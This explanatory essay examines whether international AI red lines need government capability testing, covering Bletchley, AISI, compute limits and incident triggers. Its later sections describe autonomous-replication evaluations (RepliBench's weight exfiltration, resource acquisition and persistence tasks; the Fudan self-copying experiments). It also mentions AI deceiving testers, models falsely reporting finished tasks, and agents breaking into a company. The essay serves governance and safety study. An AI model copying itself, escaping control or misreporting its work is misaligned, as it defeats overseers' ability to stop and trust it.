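# Whether enforceable international AI red lines require governments that can test AI systems

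## Red lines, evaluations and Britain's choice to test first

An international red line on artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on its development, abilities, behaviour or use that states agree nobody may cross. Chinese and Western scientists proposed a list of five in March 2024. In September 2025 a campaign whose signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state urged governments to agree on such lines, and on ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. Some of the proposals would forbid an act, such as letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others would forbid building or releasing a system because of what it can do, such as copy itself without human help or help people make weapons of mass destruction. Enforcing a ban on an ability requires some way of telling whether a system has it, and the obvious way is to test the system.

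Britain created the first government body for testing advanced AI, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers chose to build up the ability to test before deciding on binding limits. This approach is based on the claim that governments have to measure before they can prohibit, which could be true for some red lines and false for others.

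### Models, evaluations and thresholds

An AI model is a program that gets most of its abilities from training, in which developers pass enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjust its internal numbers. Because developers do not write these abilities in by hand, they find out what a model can do largely by trying it. The most advanced models are called "frontier" models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day, and to narrower systems that could do harm on the same scale. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is, though it is just as dangerous as it was. A red line therefore needs to name an ability and state how much of it is too much, rather than rely on the word "frontier".

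An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, a tester can instruct a system to copy itself onto a rented computer and see whether it succeeds. Testing whether the system would try this unprompted requires a different experiment, which may give a different result. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a system's full ability, because too little effort makes a system look less capable than it is.

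The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that set up AISI, gives a working definition of evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties. It adds that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release. An enforceable ban on an ability, however, needs a threshold, the measured value at which a red line counts as crossed. Without one, ministers are free to act on an evaluation's results or ignore them.

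Autonomous replication and weapons uplift pose different problems for a tester. Autonomous replication means that an AI system makes and runs working copies of itself without human help. The fear is that once copies run on machines outside the developer's control, switching off the original would not stop them. Whether a system can replicate depends on the system itself and on the tools and internet access its operators have given it. Weapons uplift is how much more a person achieves at a dangerous task with AI than without it, so it also depends on the person's skills and on what they could have found in a library. A trained chemist may gain little where a beginner gains a lot.

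### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the resulting declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or from systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend, and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They were alarmed partly because nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made their abilities hard to predict. They therefore promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop its own risk-based policies, including evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and expertise inside government. They also agreed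 to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

The Bletchley Declaration prohibits no AI systems and sets no thresholds or penalties. Its signatories accepted that their policies might differ according to national circumstances and law. The declaration says that companies developing frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but it places no duty on them that a court could enforce.

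Participants at the summit also raised stronger ideas. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several thought that the companies' voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course, and there was agreement on the need for common international safety standards that were "scientifically measurable". Some suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, perhaps only once it reached certain capability thresholds, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Such a gate is close to a red line, because a model that fails stays off the market. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. Participants left all of these ideas for later summits. On the second day, a number of countries and companies agreed on a plan for state-led testing of the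 next generation of models before release. The countries promised to develop evaluation "depending on their circumstances", and the companies promised to support independent testing of their next models.

So by the close of the summit the testing had backers and a plan, while the gates were an item for a future agenda.

### AISI at its founding

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government team announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three initial functions were to develop and run evaluations of advanced systems; to carry out basic research on AI safety, including how to improve evaluations; and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public on a voluntary basis.

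Both running examples were on its first list of things to test. Weapons acquisition and help with biological and chemical science came under "dual-use capabilities", and autonomous replication came under loss of control, along with the ability to deceive human operators. The other two priorities were effects on society and the strength of developers' safeguards.

Officials argued that the government should test models the companies had already tested because the companies' tests followed no common standard and no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. They also wrote that only a state can run evaluations that bear on national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. This second argument is strongest for weapons. To judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent is any good, a tester has to know how to make one, and governments have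 good reason not to circulate that knowledge. The argument is much weaker for replication, where the test consists of ordinary computing tasks that a private laboratory could set.

A government's capacity to evaluate AI depends on people, methods, computing power, secret knowledge and access to the models. Britain could supply most of these itself. The Taskforce's researchers became AISI's first staff, the defence and security community would lend its expertise, and AISI got priority use of the national AI computing programme, including a new supercomputer at Bristol. The government also committed to maintaining the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding level each year to the end of the decade, as long as it was still needed. For access to the models, however, it relied on the leading companies, which had pledged to let the Taskforce see their systems first. The government said it would seek the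 same for AISI, but it claimed no legal power to demand it.

The paper said that AISI would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for whether a model was released. It also warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a system can do, and it included evaluators' tendency to underestimate systems in AISI's research agenda.

Despite that modesty, the paper claimed that AISI's evidence on risks would, in the long run, "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". AISI's possible projects included methods of checking compliance with the AI rules of Britain or other countries. This is the kind of verification that matters for a treaty, where one party needs to check that another is keeping the agreement. The paper also stated that governments "will only be able to develop effective policy and regulatory responses" once they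 understand the technology better. The testing-first approach depends on this claim, but the paper offered no example from another technology to support it and did not explain how much understanding would be enough.

### The calls for red lines

Four months after Bletchley, on 10 and 11 March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, met in Beijing. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories to the statement that came out of it. Among them were the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and, by the newsletter's account, some British government officials. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which its signatories described as a list to be extended:

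- A system must not have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- A system must not act so as to gain undue power or influence.
- A system must not substantially raise anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
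- A system must not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- A system must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four.

The red line on deception protects the others, because a system that can fool its testers makes their results on replication or weapons unreliable. The signatories made that ability a violation in itself. The line on weapons contains the word "substantially", for which the signatories gave no figure. Applying it requires measuring uplift and deciding how much is too much.

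The Beijing signatories saw this gap and wrote that researchers should develop methods to make the lines operational before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. Like Britain, they put measurement before enforcement, but they named the prohibitions before either. They also placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross a line. Delegates at Bletchley had put off adopting such a presumption of danger. Placing the burden on developers changes the skills a government needs, since checking a company's evidence is easier than producing it, though officials would still have to understand the tests.

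Part of the Beijing plan could start without any tests of what models can do. The signatories wanted governments to immediately register all models and training runs above certain thresholds of either capability or computing power. Computing power is an easily measured proxy for capability, which is hard to measure. Countries would then align their domestic rules, and an international audit would decide whose companies could sell into global markets. On the meeting's second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, though such a response commits a government to very little. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* named domestic authorities as the recipients of the developers' evidence, and suggested that an international body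 could in time set standards for verifying what those authorities did.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines addressed a wider public. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the United Nations (UN) on 22 September 2025. Its launch document, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley as organisers. More than 200 prominent people had signed by the launch, and the number has since passed 300.

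The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines that holds all advanced AI providers to shared thresholds, with the lines operational and "robust enforcement mechanisms" in place by the end of 2026. It does not specify the lines. The campaign's organisers leave that to scientists and diplomats and offer only examples, including both of the abilities discussed here. They would forbid both developing and deploying systems that can replicate without human authorisation, but for weapons of mass destruction they would forbid only deployment. A test just before release is early enough for a ban on deployment but too late for a ban on development, because by the time a tester finds the ability, someone has already built the system.

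The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines propose that an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, check compliance. They think the network of national AI safety institutes, of which AISI was the first, is well placed to help. By December 2026 they hoped for either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, both well short of the operational agreement with enforcement that the Call seeks. Governments are not meeting the Call's deadline. On 23 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks.

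### Two readings of the British choice

British testing can be seen as a step toward prohibition. A ban on self-copying systems needs an agreed definition of self-copying, someone competent to check for it, and other states that trust the checker. No government had these in 2023, and AISI's evaluations, research and channels to other countries look like an attempt to supply them. If this view is right, thresholds can be expected to appear as the tests improve, followed by legal consequences.

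Testing may also have taken the place of prohibition. A minister under pressure to act can point to the tests. Each new model needs testing afresh, so the evidence is never complete and no decision falls due. Because companies let testers in voluntarily, a government that wants to keep its access has a reason not to threaten them with bans. On this view, a lack of good tests was not the real obstacle to prohibition, and better tests would only lead to more testing.

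Recent diplomacy lends the second view a little support. On 21 November 2026, states ended a week of UN talks on autonomous weapons by agreeing to continue them until 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A rule that a human must control the decision to kill does not depend on evaluating a frontier model. Activists blamed military powers, particularly Russia and the United States, for blocking stronger language. This is evidence about those powers more than about Britain, but it means that a red line can stall for reasons that have little to do with measurement.

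## Which red lines need a capability test to be enforced

The claim that governments have to measure before they can prohibit packs several steps into one. The British paper that set up AISI stated the conclusion and left out the steps, but the argument needs something like these five premises:

1. An enforceable line needs a condition that the parties can find met or unmet.
2. For dangerous abilities, finding this out takes a measurement.
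3. Rival states will not trust developers' measurements of their own systems.
4. Governments, or a body they build, must therefore be able to measure.
5. Once they can measure, they will draw lines.

The last premise is a prediction about politicians, and it could be false even if all the others were true. Whether rival states trust each other's measurements matters only if enforcement requires measurement. The argument's scope therefore depends on premises 1 and 2. Because premise 2 covers only dangerous abilities, the argument does not apply to red lines that don't depend on what a system can do.

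People who say that a red line "needs" a test can mean several things. A test may define the line, since nobody can say what counts as "substantially" helping a weapon-maker until someone chooses a way to measure help. It may set the level, by showing how much of an ability is dangerous. It may detect a breach, by showing that a particular system is over the line. Or it may persuade governments to sign, if they refuse to do so until they have seen evidence of danger or know that they can catch a cheat. A rule can need a test for some of these purposes and not others. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour means nothing without some way of measuring speed, and the police need an instrument to catch offenders. But evidence about crashes is only part of what goes into choosing the number, and parliaments set speed limits decades before anyone invented radar, when constables timed cars with stopwatches.

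The proposed red lines differ in what an enforcer has to observe, and they sort into four kinds on that basis.

| Kind of red line | Example | What someone must observe | Where a capability test comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ban | No social scoring; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | What people and institutions do with a system | Usually nowhere, unless the ban depends on how strongly the system affects people |
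| Capability ban | No system that can copy itself without human approval | What the system can do when testers try hard to draw it out | Gives the line its meaning, helps set its level and detects a breach |
| Input limit | No training run above a set number of operations | Chips, where they are and how much computing they have done | Not for detecting a breach, but for choosing the number and keeping it current |
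| Incident trigger | A developer must withdraw a system that breaks into outsiders' computers | That the event happened, and which system caused it | Not for the finding, though tests can show which other systems could do the same |

### Bans on uses

The best-known use bans are in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of the Global Call on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Act bans using AI for subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, sorting people indiscriminately by biometric features, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly), and some kinds of live remote identification, such as matching faces in a crowd.

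A city that scores its residents breaks a ban on social scoring however well its software works. To enforce the ban, officials need purchase contracts, access to the city's records and complaints from the people affected. A data-protection office has the skills to use this evidence, so the ban could take effect without a laboratory able to test frontier models.

*Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, gives a reason why testing would often be irrelevant. It separates harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, which no safeguard can remove. If the objection to social scoring is that it reduces people to objects of control, an evaluation could only show how efficiently a system does this. The organisation would base such bans on existing human rights law, under which courts already ask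 whether a practice is lawful, necessary and proportionate. It also asks governments to invest in monitoring capacity, because enforcing bans on uses of AI still requires watching those who use it.

Manipulation is a harder case. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London in December 2025. They found it difficult to define "material" manipulation and to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm, since effects vary from person to person and often come late. One of their suggestions was a capability test that would compare people working alone, people working with AI and AI working alone, to see whether the system adds more than an acceptable amount of manipulative power. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also lists large-scale persuasion among its examples of banned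 uses, but only by systems whose persuasive ability demonstrably exceeds that of human experts. Enforcing a ban on a use can therefore require someone to show that a system exceeds a capability threshold.

The red line requiring human control of nuclear launch has no such threshold. In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, and never AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The meaning is plain, and neither government needed to evaluate a model before accepting it. Compliance is still very hard to check. The experts in London pointed out that, with military systems in general, an inspector can hardly tell whether a human overseer is making a decision or rubber-stamping a machine's recommendation. Premise 1 therefore poses a real problem for the nuclear line, which is closer to a declaration than to an enforceable rule. A government that could test frontier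 models thoroughly would still face this problem, because the doubt is about what an officer does in a secret facility.

### Bans on abilities

Drafters can sometimes choose whether to ban a use or an ability. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives surveillance as an example. One rule would forbid anyone to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, but the system could still be capable of it. Another would require AI systems to be designed so that they cannot be made to do it, so an agent asked to improve a home's security would never track the neighbours. Enforcing the first rule means watching operators, while enforcing the second means testing systems, including against users who try to trick them past their safeguards.

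Whether a red line needs a capability test therefore depends partly on its wording. But a ban on use works only if someone can catch the user in time. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make biological weapons, and many countries would punish an individual who tried. A further rule against using AI to make them would add little, because the people it targets work in secret and may need to succeed only once. With autonomous replication, there may be no user to punish. For these dangers, drafters therefore prohibit the capability instead of the act, and the claim that enforcement requires measurement is strongest for these red lines.

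The OECD article contrasts replication, which involves identifiable actions and outcomes, with a ban on systems that unduly increase their own power, which is harder to define. It is unclear, for example, whether giving a persuasive answer or acquiring more computing time for a harmless task counts as seeking power. The article recommends defining which behaviour is definitely acceptable and which is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Most of this work is conceptual, so it can begin before anyone has a test, and a test cannot replace it.

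A test can measure a system's ability, but someone still has to decide the level at which the prohibition begins. The experts in London noted that AI systems already help to train other AI systems, and do so to varying degrees, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary and invite dispute. Companies have started to set such levels themselves. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, OpenAI's safety framework provides for halting further development of models above a critical level of cyberattack ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The campaign's organisers add that the companies' definitions differ and would need to be harmonised and strengthened. Participants in London thought a primary job for regulators should be measuring whether companies keep to their own limits, which would let a government begin enforcing before working out its own thresholds.

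A government could enforce a ban on an ability without measuring it if the burden of proof lay on developers, as the Beijing signatories wanted. The OECD article also favors this approach and compares it to nuclear power, where an operator has to show an extraordinarily low probability of failure before starting a plant, whether or not anyone yet knows how to build one that safe. According to the article, the developers of today's large language models probably cannot offer such proof.

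If developers can't yet prove that their models are safe, a government could block those models tomorrow by requiring that proof. This is a serious objection to the claim that governments must be able to test systems first, because a lack of good tests prevents enforcement only if the law treats untested systems as permitted. But the rule would stop harmless systems along with dangerous ones, and governments that expect to gain from AI would be slow to accept it. Officials would also have to decide which systems need proof, so that simple tools such as spellcheckers are exempt. The obvious way to sort systems without testing each one is by an easily measured property, such as the computing power used to train them.

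Timing is another reason to look at computing power. A test comes too late to enforce a ban on development, because the model already exists by then. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government could not reliably undo the breach, because nobody could verify that a developer had deleted a dangerous model. Ordinary training leaves many copies spread over many chips, along with saved checkpoints, and the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of more capable general AI, but the point about copies also holds for less drastic policies.

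### Limits on training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. With current methods, more compute generally produces a more capable model, so compute can serve as a proxy for capability. Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, as can an inspector who knows which chips are present and how long they will run.

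*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would limit AI training by the amount of compute used. States would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect could use at most 10²³ operations. MIRI's researchers would rather limit training by the abilities of the resulting system, but they think nobody can confidently predict these before training, so they use compute instead.

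The EU's AI Act also sets a compute threshold, at 10²⁵ operations, but doesn't prohibit crossing it. A general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties.

Neither number came from a test showing that danger starts there. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they chose a low figure because the harm from setting it too high could be enormous. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, describes one author's ban at 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is 25 times MIRI's figure, and another group's plan to use a judgement of unacceptable risk instead of a number. States could still adopt and enforce one of these figures, because its meaning would be clear and breaches could be detected,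 even though the level would be a guess.

A limit on compute may even catch dangers that capability tests would miss, because it does not require anyone to foresee what a very large model might do. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause in AI development, arguing that testers look only for the dangers they have thought of.

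Enforcers would have to find and monitor chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations under optimistic assumptions, and about a week to reach 10²². Someone who wanted to break a 10²⁴ limit sooner would need a much larger cluster, which is harder to hide. Inspectors could use several methods to check how such clusters are used, and none of them involves testing a model's capabilities.

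### How far a compute limit has to move

A compute limit goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a limit that starts at L has to fall to L / rᵗ after t years to cover the same ability. For example, if the compute needed falls threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations has to drop to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. If officials leave it at 10²⁵, a developer can stay within the limit after two years and still train a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations at the start.

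Inspectors can enforce the limit on computing operations by counting them, without testing any model. But they need tests to decide where to set the limit, because only a test can identify whether two models have the same ability. How often the limit has to move depends on how fast the number of operations needed for the same ability falls, and published estimates of that rate are far apart.

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute required falls threefold a year, based on the historical record of language models, and they warn that progress can jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute required 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It then estimated a rate of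 roughly threefold by looking only at openly available models, to remove the effects of competition, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. However, this estimate is for running models, and a training limit concerns making them.

Other estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, a sixtyfold fall each year, which would halve the compute required about every two months. For each of a series of capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then averages the slopes using subjective weights.

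That average is sensitive to unusual models. In a LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one contributor preferred the median for this reason, but noted that several capability levels without the suspect models still showed falls of 16- to 26-fold. A reply called those figures reasonable but perhaps slightly high. Sixtyfold is probably best read as an upper bound on current estimates. The table shows how the choice of rate affects a line at 10²⁵, and how long MIRI's prohibition at 10²⁴ would last before it had to drop to 10²², the level below which its treaty imposes no restrictions.

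| Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | A 10²⁵ line after one year | After two years | Time for a 10²⁴ line to reach 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 years |

A constant rate is a simplification, because some gains may depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, such as a hypothetical one that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. It reports a thesis that a handful of such methods account for most of the apparent progress in the main phase of training. If this is right, improvements at the frontier would help small developers much less than the table implies,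 and the line could fall more slowly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked its estimates by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, but it did not have enough data to determine whether the gains depend on scale.

The trend is certainly downward, but its size is very uncertain. If officials assume too slow a fall, they will let through models they meant to stop, and if they assume too fast a fall, they will soon be regulating half-million-dollar clusters in universities and small firms.

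### Who would move it

Groups other than states can run the tests needed to keep a compute limit current. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel use a broad set of general capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. Because the panel would track general ability, it would not have to detect when a specific danger appears. Universities and private groups already run tests of this kind, and benchmark-based estimates of the efficiency trend depend on them. The tests require no secret knowledge of pathogens or weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin until evaluation improves, and Barnett cautions that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to translate a score into a level of risk.

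Changing a compute threshold also requires authority. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, without going back for full parliamentary approval. MIRI's draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately when delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approves it, and the United States and China, as founding members, would each hold a veto. The technical body would track gains in efficiency by evaluating models from the monitored band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Either government could block an adjustment if it distrusted those evaluations. Adjusting the limits would therefore involve capability testing, which the draft leaves out of the prohibition itself, and would raise the problem of whose measurements rivals believe.

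Even a well-adjusted number has gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three:

- Letting a finished model work longer on each problem can raise its abilities without any further training.
- Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives comparable ability for much less compute.
- Fine-tuning, a short round of further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that comes to less than 10²³, which even MIRI's strict limit on further training would allow.

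*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggests a sensible way to combine training compute with capability tests. Compute would set the minimum level of control for a system, and tests for dangerous abilities would count most in decisions about the highest levels. The strictest result on any measure would apply, so a small training run would not lower the level of a system that had shown dangerous abilities. Under this scheme, a government could start with compute and add capability tests as they matured.

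Compute limits are the one kind of limit on powerful AI that governments could enforce without capability tests, but they become less effective while governments develop those tests. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations that was right when Britain founded AISI in November 2023 would have had to drop to about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later. Barnett argues that if the trend continues, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and limiting compute would no longer work. He adds that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies. Barnett wants the restrictions, and his argument assumes that the compute needed for dangerous abilities will keep falling as it has for benchmark scores. But even a rate well below sixtyfold would be a concern.

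### Lines that incidents trigger

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Investigators established this afterwards, as they would for any other break-in, without needing an earlier test result. States could write a red line that works the same way. If a developer's system did a specified harmful thing in the real world, the developer would have to withdraw it, stop training its successors or submit to inspection. Enforcers would have to establish that the event occurred and which system was responsible.

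A red line based on what a system has done avoids the problem of elicitation. If a system has broken into a company, it is clearly able to do so, whereas testers who fail to make a system do something can never be sure they tried hard enough. But a year without incidents does not show that a system lacks the ability, since it may not have had the opportunity, or nobody may have noticed an incident.

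The Future Society treats incidents as more than grounds for punishment. Near misses can show that a system is approaching a line, and a pattern of incidents can reveal harms that nobody had thought to draw a line against. Because the abilities of general-purpose systems are hard to foresee, some of the most important lines may come from experience. An incident can also help set the capability level for a line, because once investigators know which system did the damage, testers can check which other systems are at least as capable.

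The weakness is obvious for the two dangers that worry drafters most. A government that banned a system only after it had helped cause an epidemic would have acted too late. On replication, Barnett cites work at the research organisation RAND on countermeasures as extreme as electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would certainly stop a dangerous system that had spread. Incident triggers suit harms that people notice, can trace to a particular system and can survive, such as a break-in at a company. They also depend on the victim coming forward and the developer handing over its records, and a state running a secret programme would do neither.

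### Whether agreement waits for measurement

States have repeatedly agreed on AI prohibitions before anyone could measure compliance. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that calls for an end to AI systems for social scoring and mass surveillance. The nuclear understanding between the United States and China followed in 2024. No court can enforce either agreement, which may be why states accepted them. The EU's bans are binding, but its member states share a legal system and courts. None of these cases shows that rivals would accept a burdensome, enforceable limit without being able to check each other's compliance.

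According to The Future Society, the experts in London widely agreed that states had to set red lines and some basic commitments before work on verification capacity, shared standards and lasting enforcement could take shape. This is the reverse of the British order. Their order makes some sense, because a finance ministry will more readily pay for inspectors when there is a rule for them to enforce. But this is the opinion of an invited group at a meeting convened by an organisation that campaigns for red lines, and many of them warned that the lines could become purely symbolic without technical verification.

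They listed measurement as one of several obstacles to agreement. The others included the rivalry between the United States and China, the military value of offensive weapons and the likelihood that governments would claim exemptions for national security. Better evaluations would not remove these other obstacles.

For weapons of mass destruction, several participants doubted that a new agreement was needed. They proposed asking international courts to interpret the existing conventions on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as covering help from AI systems. States agreed to prohibit biological and chemical weapons decades ago, so under this approach they would not have to negotiate a new red line. A court would still have to decide how much help from a model counts as assistance in making a weapon, and it would need evidence of how much the model improves someone's ability to make one.

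## Measuring autonomous replication

No convention on autonomous replication exists for a court to interpret, so states would have to write the prohibition from scratch. Anyone applying the Beijing scientists' version would first have to decide what counts as a copy. Almost any program can duplicate a file, but the system people fear would copy its own model out of its developer's control, find computers to run on, pay for them and keep running when someone tried to switch it off. Researchers have drawn the line at several points between these extremes, and their conclusions about whether AI has crossed it depend heavily on where they drew it.

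### The parts of the ability

Britain's contribution was a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing systems. AISI's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, covers agents, which are models connected to software tools so that they can carry out a task over many steps. Its designers worked backwards from a successful escape to the things a system would need to be able to do, and arrived at four abilities:

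- Obtaining weights. The weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. The tests measure whether an agent can get a model's weights out of a controlled environment.
- Replicating onto compute, which means installing itself on new computers and running there.
- Obtaining resources, either money or computing power, to run the new copies.
- Persistence, which means keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control for extended periods.

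The designers divided these abilities into 20 families of related tasks. AISI's announcement lists 65 tasks in all, though one caption gives 86. In one family, an agent has to open an account with a cloud provider, and in another, pass an identity check like those banks run on new customers. A third tests whether an agent can set up copies of itself across a network, and whether a copy can then do the same. AISI ran the tests in sealed-off environments and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment processors.

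AISI tested seven frontier models and concluded that none could yet do every part of autonomous replication. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 when tested on their hardest variants. The difference matters for a red line because variants of a task can differ in ways a drafter might forget to specify. In the weights family, for example, the difficulty depends on how well the server holding the weights is protected. Two inspectors could both test for "obtaining weights" and reach opposite conclusions because one chose a better-protected server.

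AISI measured success with pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only about 6.7 per cent of the time scores 50 per cent, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. A score above 50 per cent therefore does not mean that the model usually succeeds. The measure is still a reasonable way to assess a danger, because an escaped system could try more than once.

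Models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as choosing and renting a suitable computer, and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely and struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to build a lasting installation from scratch. AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially, because image generators had improved since the tests.

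AISI reasons that a system that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own. This inference needs care, because some models reported finishing tasks they had never begun. AISI does not claim that a system that passed every task could combine them to replicate.

### The Fudan result

Four months before RepliBench, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had already crossed the red line for self-replication. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built two agents on models with publicly downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They told each agent to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, running copy that had the same functions as the original. The Qwen agent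 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the Llama agent in 5 of 10, and neither ever refused the instruction.

In one failed trial, an agent that could not start its copy diagnosed a possible conflict between programs and shut down its own model. Other trials succeeded, and some trials took more than 30 steps of planning and action without human help.

The agents had a good deal of help. They began in a folder containing their own code and weights, on a machine with eight high-end chips, enough to run two copies at once, and could run commands directly on it. The scaffolding, the program that connects a model to its tools and prompts it to act, made them plan three steps ahead. Nobody guarded the weights, charged for the computer or tried to stop the copy. Pan and colleagues had first run the experiment successfully between two linked computers, then moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

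In a later and larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves to a device they had access to. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion weights to 70 per cent at 123 billion.

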